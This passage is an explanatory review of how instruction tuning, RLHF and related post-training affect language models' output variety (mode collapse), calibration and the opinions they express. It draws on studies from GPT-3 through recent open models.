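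One of the prompts shows how instruction tuning could have helped. The writer says they dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's and haven't collected them, then asks, "Where are my clothes?" The base model continued in the writer's voice: "I have a lot of clothes." The newer model replied that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. The base model may have been able to work this out too, but it was continuing a monologue. That difference cannot explain every improvement, because the newer model also did better on an unfinished story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, a prompt that suits a base model well. GPT-3's continuation strayed to the founding of a cremation association, while the newer model wrote that the ash made the lemonade more bitter.

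Alexander's choice of prompts also exaggerated the improvement. The outputs are random samples, and he retested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed. If a model that gets each prompt right half the time fails six of them, it will on average get three right on a second try without having improved. Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author, reran the full set from 2020. According to Marcus, Davis found that the newer model gave fewer wild answers and got some prompts right that the older one had failed, but did worse on others, and that the overall gain was much smaller. In a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander reported that a five-year-old had scored 73% on the same questions, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

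A similar argument concerned nonsense questions. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter identified the model he tested only as "GPT-3", so his examples are not evidence about either base or instruction-tuned models. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant named the model they used, text-davinci-002. It was prompted to answer "yo be real" to any nonsense question. It did so when asked how a poppycock can reveal its inner confabulation, but also when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, which is a sensible question. When the participant added "don't know" as a permitted answer, the model gave that answer to the Harding question instead.

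Another participant objected that the prompt made the task much easier by saying that some questions would be nonsense. Suppose the model initially gives a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense without this warning, and a 1 in 3 chance with it. To become 80% sure that the question is nonsense, it would need evidence favouring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 without the warning, but only 8 to 1 with it. The test therefore shows that text-davinci-002 could recognise some nonsense when told to look for it, but not that it would do so for a user who gave no warning.

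### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page with a chat box. Users did not have to choose a model, a temperature or a stop sequence, and they could correct or extend an answer by replying to it. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to a *New York Times* figure that Lee and colleagues cite. Participants in the LessWrong discussion reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt, though one said it still often made things up.

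The people who made ChatGPT had not expected it to be so successful. In Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said the company saw it as a "research preview". Heaven describes ChatGPT as a more polished version of a technology that was already two years old. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said the team had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

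ChatGPT had shown some signs of appeal before its release. Fedus told The Verge (2024) that about 10% of an early test group used it every day, and another team member recalled two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. John Schulman made the final decision to launch only two weeks before the release.

The models' underlying abilities are unlikely to explain the rush, because OpenAI's API already offered other GPT-3.5 models, including text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The new part was the combination of training for conversation and free, simple access.

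The Stanford crossword task suggests how well a chat box would have worked without instruction tuning. People who typed messages to an "AI Teammate" in a chat window rated their enjoyment at 1.92 out of 5 when the teammate was davinci and 2.91 when it was text-davinci-001. In the conversation task, however, the software put example dialogues before each message, and people were almost as willing to talk to davinci again as to text-davinci-001. OpenAI could therefore probably have offered a tolerable chatbot for small talk using a base model and a hidden prompt. A general assistant would have been harder, because a few fixed examples would have had to work for every request.

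The crossword software also sent the model only the latest message, while ChatGPT could use earlier messages. The ratings therefore do not measure how much ChatGPT gained from letting people follow up on its answers.

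## Did the outputs become less varied, and which training step is responsible?

Text-davinci-001 tended to answer "I have a cat" by asking for the cat's name. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same output where many would be acceptable. The term comes from work on earlier generative models.

The usual measure of variety is entropy, which the tests for social bias applied to pairs of sentences. For any number of possible outputs, the formula is

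H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each output. If a model is equally likely to name any of the 101 integers from 0 to 100, H is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. If it gives one number a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 100, H is only about 1.13 bits. An entropy of H bits represents as much variety as 2^H equally likely outputs, so the second model is about as varied as an even choice between two numbers.

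### Favourite numbers and fixed phrases

The best-known early report of mode collapse in a language model is janus's 2022 post about text-davinci-002, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. One test used a prompt in which someone asks for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the reply begins "Ok, the integer is". Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favoured 97. With other prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. Even when the prompt said the number came from a fair die, the model gave the highest number the most probability.

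The wording of text-davinci-002's answers was just as predictable. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. To test how stable the response was, janus changed a sentence in the middle and had the model continue from there. After one such change, the model still ended with exactly the same sentence, which left the matter up to the individual.

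Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the responses changed little, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose that one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4, the first token still has 91%. At 1.9 it falls to 39%, but the sensible alternatives get only 10% and the unsuitable tokens get 51%.

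The collapse depended on the prompt. When janus wrote the request for a random number as an interactive Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did, and code-davinci-002, its actual base model, spread it more evenly still. The training had therefore left the model able to produce a wide spread of numbers, but much less likely to do so in a question-and-answer format.

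*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply written at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, reran the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO. The model did not favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. However, two of the four prompts were lines from a computer session, a kind of prompt on which janus had already found little collapse.

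The reply also revisited an internet-style story about a lawyer for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In text-davinci-002's continuations, the narrator had kept walking out. The same thing happened in six of ten continuations by davinci, which suggests that the prompt caused some of the repetition. But the test used a temperature of 0.3, which would make any model more repetitive.

### Sameness across whole texts

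The writer Gwern, commenting on the reply, argued that next-token entropy could miss the problem. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many equally good moves that all lead to a win. Similarly, a model may have many ways to phrase each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding party, as one model trained with reinforcement learning did.

Suppose one model writes ten-sentence stories that all have the same plot, but chooses among eight equally likely wordings for each sentence. Its entropy is 10 × log₂ 8, or 30 bits, enough for about a billion different texts. Another model chooses among eight equally likely plots and always tells each one in the same words. Its entropy is only 3 bits, yet most readers would call its stories more varied.

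Gwern, who had written poetry with the models, ranked davinci first for variety, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003, whose verse read like greeting cards. This is one person's impression, but it shows how text-davinci-003 could pass the number test and still be monotonous. Gwern suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The person who replied had tried this and given up because the method put similar texts far apart.

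Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, requested 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, varying the type of story, its audience, and the imagined author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. To compare the stories' subject matter, he used a program that grouped them by shared vocabulary. The gpt-3.5-turbo stories formed many recognisable groups, including one about a man called Kofi, a village and a tree, and the name Amara recurred regardless of the imagined author. Most stories from davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 fitted no clear group.

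Hamilton attributes the repetition to too much alignment training. But he tested no base model, and text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF without showing the same pattern. His results therefore suggest that something in the later chat training caused the repetition, rather than RLHF in general. Some of the older models' apparent variety may also have been incoherence, since rambling stories would be hard to group.

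### Essays written with a model's help

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested whether a model's lack of variety carries over to what people write with it. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, a third of them written alone, a third with davinci and a third with text-davinci-003. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

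People used the two models almost equally. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each, and the models wrote about a third of the text. The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much it overlapped with the lists for other essays on the same topic.

| | No model | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
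| Key points that were unique | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Five-word phrases that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

(The share of unique key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one. Text-davinci-003 came last at all four settings tried.)

Only the essays written with text-davinci-003 showed a statistically significant increase in overlap. They overlapped about 8% more than essays written alone, a modest effect that came from the model's contributions. The parts that people wrote themselves were as varied as before. Because the writers were doing an ordinary task, this experiment avoids judging a model by odd prompts. But text-davinci-003 also has a newer base model than davinci, which may account for part of the difference.

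### Comparing supervised fine-tuning with RLHF

To find out which step reduces variety, researchers need models that differ by only one step. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made such a pair in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

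The researchers measured variety in wording, meaning and logic. They scored variety in logic by how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. After PPO, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, but there was no real difference in logic. Summaries of *different* posts also became more alike, though the change was smaller.

They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. The chosen summaries of different posts were about as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's, or more so. The reward model's scoring therefore cannot by itself explain why summaries of different posts became more alike after PPO, so the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

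Kirk and colleagues then tried raising the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the supervised model. This made summaries of the same post even less varied, and worse, for reasons the researchers did not find. One would expect a higher penalty to preserve variety, and the 2023 reply to janus had argued that the penalty should protect RLHF models from collapse.

The researchers did not measure the base model's variety, so their results don't show how much of it supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already removed. In early tests on models trained to follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, worked badly on longer responses.

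### One base model and four tuned versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four instruction-tuned versions of it, all in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three come from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: supervised fine-tuning (Tülu-SFT), DPO (Tülu-DPO) and the final reinforcement learning (Tülu-Full). The fourth, Llama-Instruct, is Meta's own version, trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a step that selects the best of several outputs.

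The researchers asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were uneven, with 7 the most common, but by a standard measure of deviation the four tuned versions were each roughly ten or more times further from uniform. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, while Tülu-SFT was the least distorted of the tuned versions. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, so the training seems to have exaggerated a human habit that the base model had already learned.

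The result partly reversed when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did. The table shows how far these sequences deviated from uniform (lower is better) and the net scores in two games (higher is better).

| 70-billion-parameter version | Deviation in sequences | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
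|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.2 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu-SFT | 21.8 | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu-DPO | 22.9 | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu-Full | 18.3 | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.6 | −50.1 | −38.0 |

An even spread doesn't make the sequences random, though. The tuned versions most often produced sequences with no repeated number. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base model's sequences most often had three. A model that avoids repeats uses ten of the eleven numbers every time, which makes the totals look even but the later numbers in each sequence easier to guess. At 8 billion parameters there was no reversal, and the base model was also the most even.

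The games test whether an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A player who chooses each move with probability one third scores 0 on average, whatever the opponent does.

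The program counters the model's most likely move, so the model loses whenever it plays that move. The share of rounds lost therefore measures how predictable the model was. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49% of rounds and Llama-Instruct lost 67%, compared with 33% for a random player. The tuned versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. In hide-and-seek, where the program searched the model's most likely hiding place, a random player would score about 71. The base model scored 51, and every tuned version except Tülu-SFT scored below zero.

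In the last test, the models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, five per model on each topic. Crowd workers compared poems from the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tülu-Full in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness or which poem they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred on one and the most pleasant on none. Preference rankings correlated somewhat with pleasantness rankings (0.34) but not with originality rankings (−0.08).

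Four contests is a small sample, but if the three models were evenly matched, a given model would win all four only about 1% of the time. The winning poem on coffee is unusual, since it mentions adenosine, receptors and synapses. That doesn't make it good, though, and the base model's poems had the worst typical rank for preference.

### Models that can describe a spread but not produce it

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, calling the model once for each imaginary person. This method needs answers that vary as people's do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examined this use in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

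The error measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model always answers A, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. With this target, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to state the probabilities in a single response, it gave 70% and 30%.

That contrast is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt stated the target. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to estimate the answers itself. Its results were an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones when it was called once for each of 100 imaginary people, and 0.22 when it was asked once for the overall percentages. So GPT-4o could estimate how opinions varied much better than its separate answers suggested.

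To see where the narrowing comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their tuned versions on five made-up target distributions, such as a fair coin. After tuning, the average distance from the targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. There were exceptions, such as a 70–30 split that the tuned Llama model matched almost perfectly while its base model was off by 0.15. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

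OLMo 2, whose developers released a model from every stage of training, shows how the error builds up.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

About 41% of the total increase came with supervised fine-tuning, 44% with DPO and 15% with reinforcement learning. These shares apply only to this order of training. DPO might have had a different effect without supervised fine-tuning first.

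The researchers also varied the amount of tuning directly. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added the result back to the base model. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, setting it to 1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction.

| α | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to tuned |
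|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the change in parameters must have caused the rise. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of code-focused pretraining had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model. The narrowing therefore seems specific to training on instructions and responses, rather than a result of further training in general, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

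### Why training narrows the outputs

One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a narrow set of responses. This fits the results for Mistral and for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found 11 words that turn up in 88.3% of them, including the names Elias and Elara, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data. The pattern appears in 3,053 of 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data.

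That is only about 4% of the stories. A model that matched its training stories would write about lighthouse keepers called Elias occasionally rather than most of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and the five prompts in the experiment may have resembled the requests for which those particular stories were written. Still, the gap suggests that the model learned the pattern by imitation and that something else made it more frequent.

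Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less varied or more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors. Fine-tuning on examples that are varied enough can therefore preserve variety or even increase it.

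Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually scores one response at a time. A joke earns the same score whether the model tells it once or a thousand times, so apart from the KL penalty, the best strategy is always to tell the highest-scoring joke. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares two ways of training on school mathematics problems. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with its group's average, lowered three measures of variety in all three runs. RFT, a form of fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, raised them in every run. One of the measures counts different answers to the same problem, so part of that rise could come from more wrong answers.

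Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, according to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Suppose that 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A reward model that predicts this exactly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. By the formula for π* given earlier, if a model starts out equally likely to write either reply and is trained with β = 1, it will end up writing A 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. If it starts out writing A 90% of the time, it will end up at 93%. With the β of 0.02 used for InstructGPT, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of e^(0.405/0.02), over 600 million, so the model would almost never write B.

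A third explanation is that labellers prefer familiar text, which is called typicality bias. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, attributes much of the collapse to this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the finding as showing that labellers tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even among equally correct responses. Collecting more ratings does not remove such a bias, because the reward model learns it more accurately.

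A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that the reward is a response's real quality plus α log π_SFT(y | x), a bonus for being likely under the supervised model (this α has nothing to do with the one above). Putting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

Among equally good responses, the bonus works like a lower temperature. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the supervised model's probabilities are raised to the power of 6 and then rescaled to sum to 1. If the supervised model tells one joke 20% of the time and nine equally good jokes 8.9% of the time each, the fully trained model tells the first about 94% of the time, even though a bonus of this size means labellers prefer that joke to any one of the others in only 52% of comparisons.

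The three causes can work together. Examples and labellers' tastes influence which responses a model favours, and training for a high score turns a slight preference into a strong one. Labellers' tastes cannot explain the GRPO result if the score depends only on correct answers. Some models also became less varied without any preference training, so training for a high score cannot be the cause there. West and Potts' results also point to both main stages. Their 70-billion-parameter Tülu model lost 45 points at hide-and-seek with supervised fine-tuning and another 36 with DPO, while the final reinforcement learning changed little.

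The answer may also depend on which kind of variety one measures. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. That would help reconcile the number tests, in which text-davinci-003 looked varied, with Gwern's experience of its poetry.

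Developers can easily miss the loss of variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on Gwern's website, points out that post-training often makes the default response much better, while the sameness shows only across many responses. The labellers who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 ranked one output per model for each prompt, so a model that always told the same good joke would not have been ranked lower for repeating it.

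### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a different prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, the method the 2025 paper is named after, the user asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, and a program then draws one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user doesn't need access to the model's parameters or token probabilities. Jang and colleagues' method of asking for survey percentages is essentially the same, and the two methods did about equally well on their survey questions.

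For simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description of the person. This reduced the average distance from the survey results from 0.46 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 when asking for percentages. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had no effect, and raising the temperature to 1.5 helped only slightly. For some of their made-up targets, the model favoured one answer so strongly that restoring a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

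Banning a model's favourite choices tends to produce new favourites, as when GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found the same with names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. When they banned the most overused names, others became overused, and the share of names that exist among real people fell by more than half.

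Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method has the model write a story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names, each with a probability. A program chooses among the sets, giving less weight to names that the model has already used often. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to 250. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the proposed sets, which reduced that chance by 89% even without the program's record of past names. The method changed only the names, so other details, such as a character's job as a lighthouse keeper, stayed the same.

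Other remedies change the model itself. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) starts from a method that runs a base model and its tuned version together. The base model writes the next token where many continuations are plausible, and the tuned model writes the punctuation and the more predictable tokens. Because this method needs two models for every response, Sahu and colleagues used it only to produce 12,000 training examples. They put markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the tuned model on these examples. The new model inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them.

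With Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of difference in meaning between stories rose from 0.309 to 0.458. The share of names of people and places that were unique across all the stories rose from 12% to 25%. A language-model judge also rated the plots as more varied in all five models tested. Three students compared sets of five stories on 50 topics. They found the new model's sets more creative in 70% of cases and more varied in 57%, though the 57% result could be due to chance.

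The extra variety also seemed to help later training. Sahu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with and without their method. On competition problems unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.8% with the method and from 43.2% to 43.8% without it. Reinforcement learning depends on trying different solutions and rewarding the ones that work, so a model that always tries the same approach has little to learn from.

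The method lowered the quality of the stories, though it is uncertain by how much. The students agreed so little about which stories were better that the researchers left out the students' quality ratings. A scoring model trained on people's judgements of writing rated the new Llama model's stories higher than the old one's (6.65 against 5.93 out of 10), but the largest model's score fell from 7.39 to 6.32. A language-model judge rated all five models' stories less relevant to the prompt, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

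## What happened to the models' confidence and opinions?

Post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs. This makes its stories less varied. It also makes the model more confident on questions with a right answer, which is a problem if it is not also right more often. The match between a model's confidence and its accuracy is called calibration.

### Why a base model's probabilities are forecasts

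The average pretraining penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a question appears in many documents, and 70% of them continue with answer A and 30% with answer B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.61. The penalty would be 0.69 at 50% and 0.93 at 95%. A base model's 70% can therefore be read as a forecast that 70% of documents that start this way continue with A.

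Such a forecast favours a myth if most web pages repeat it. On exam questions this matters less, because most published answers are right.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model's probabilities are still forecasts, but now of what the example responses contain. RLHF instead favours giving the highest-scoring answer every time, however often that answer is right. The KL penalty limits how far the probabilities shift, but they end up combining a forecast with a preference for high-scoring answers.

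*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. Base models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated. The paper's theory is that a model is calibrated when it can predict the meaning of its answer before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning before an answer can therefore harm calibration too.

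### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has 55% confidence in five answers, of which three are right, and 85% confidence in the other five, of which four are right. Accuracy and confidence differ by 5 percentage points in each bin, so the ECE is 5%. If further training raises the confidence of every answer to 95% without changing the answers, all ten fall into one bin with 70% accuracy, and the ECE rises to 25%.

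A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For example, a model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero.

In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training.

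In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They measured confidence both by the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers and by the percentage it stated when asked how likely its answer was to be right. Here are the MMLU results in per cent, with the base model first in each cell.

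| Model | Accuracy | ECE of probabilities | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

Across the three tests, the tuned models' probabilities were worse calibrated in all nine comparisons. Accuracy changed by about 5 points or less in eight of them, and in the ninth, Mistral gained 12 points on a test of common sense.

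Stated confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but its calibration improved in six. On a set of school science questions, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 both got 82.2% right. The base model's average stated confidence was 49.2% and the tuned model's was 90.4%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. When a base model states a percentage, it is predicting what number would appear in a document at that point, so there is little reason to expect the number to match the model's own accuracy.

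Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen3 models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after post-training, at every size and with all three methods of estimating confidence. The tuned models' confidence was also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Base models can also help correct an overconfident tuned model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of small base models to adjust that of larger tuned ones, without needing the right answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

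### Whose opinions the models expressed

Opinion questions have no right answer, but researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of people's answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this for nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the models with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups within it.

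Their score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of answer options and W is the average number of steps that probability must move along the options to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
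|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

Davinci's opinions were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, while text-davinci-003's were closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. The drop in similarity score from davinci to text-davinci-003 was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals.

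The change of base model in 2022 complicates this comparison too. Text-davinci-001 is the only tuned model in the table that OpenAI built on davinci. It was still closest to moderates and people with low incomes, though by tiny margins. It had moved further from conservatives than from liberals, so the cleaner comparison, with davinci, shows a smaller shift in the same direction.

The answers also became much more concentrated. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, for example on approval of Joe Biden. This lowers its score even when it picks a group's most common answer. If a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% across four ordered options, a model that always picks the first scores 0.67, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83. The measure therefore favours models that spread their probability across the options, which may be why ada, the smallest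 base model, scored highest for every group in the table.

To allow for this, Santurkar and colleagues shifted each political group's answers on contentious topics towards that group's most common answer. Text-davinci-003's answers were close to these exaggerated versions of liberal and moderate opinion. The researchers describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups.

They also note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the labellers in the InstructGPT paper. This is weak evidence that the labellers' own views caused the shift, because OpenAI has not said who rated outputs for its commercial models. A tuned model from AI21 Labs answered much like the base models. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives on some topics, such as religion.

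### Can the models tell groups apart?

Researchers who simulate surveys usually tell the model what kind of person to answer as. Most of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested gave answers somewhat closer to a group's own when told to answer as one of its members, but they still matched some groups better than others.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which way groups differ, for example whether married or unmarried people are more likely to answer yes. They split the respondents from the same survey collection in half and found 141 clear differences between groups in one half. In the other half, 95% of these differences went the same way. Random guessing would get 50% right.

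| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 53.5% | 61.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 60.3% | 56.7% |
| Mistral | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 62.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Only Llama 3.1 improved by too much to put down to chance. Tülu 3 starts from the same base model. The comparison used only 58 questions, so it could have missed changes of several points in the other families. But the base models were already far below 95%, so post-training did not create the gap between the models and people.

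Post-training made the size of the models' probabilities less realistic. Zhou and colleagues compared eight model families with survey answers by age and sex. In six families, the base model fitted people's answers clearly better than the tuned model. Adjusting each model's temperature to fit some of the survey data removed almost all of this advantage, which suggests that the tuned models' main fault was overconfidence. Changing the temperature never changes which group a model rates as more likely to say yes, so it cannot correct a difference in the wrong direction. On another set of survey questions, the adjusted tuned models closed only 12 to 29% of the gap between a 50–50 guess and people's actual answers.

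### Using base models to simulate people

Some researchers have gone back to base models to simulate people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* treats a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, which the conversation so far narrows down. A few demographic facts narrow it only slightly, so two runs with the same description can produce quite different people. A sample of someone's messages or a long life story identifies a speaker better.

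The paper compares models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model's probabilities match how people write, its perplexity should be similar on people's messages and on its own. For replies on Reddit, the Qwen2.5 14B base model had a perplexity of 12.9 on people's messages and 16.5 on its own. The tuned version's perplexity was 32.2 on people's messages and 2.8 on its own.

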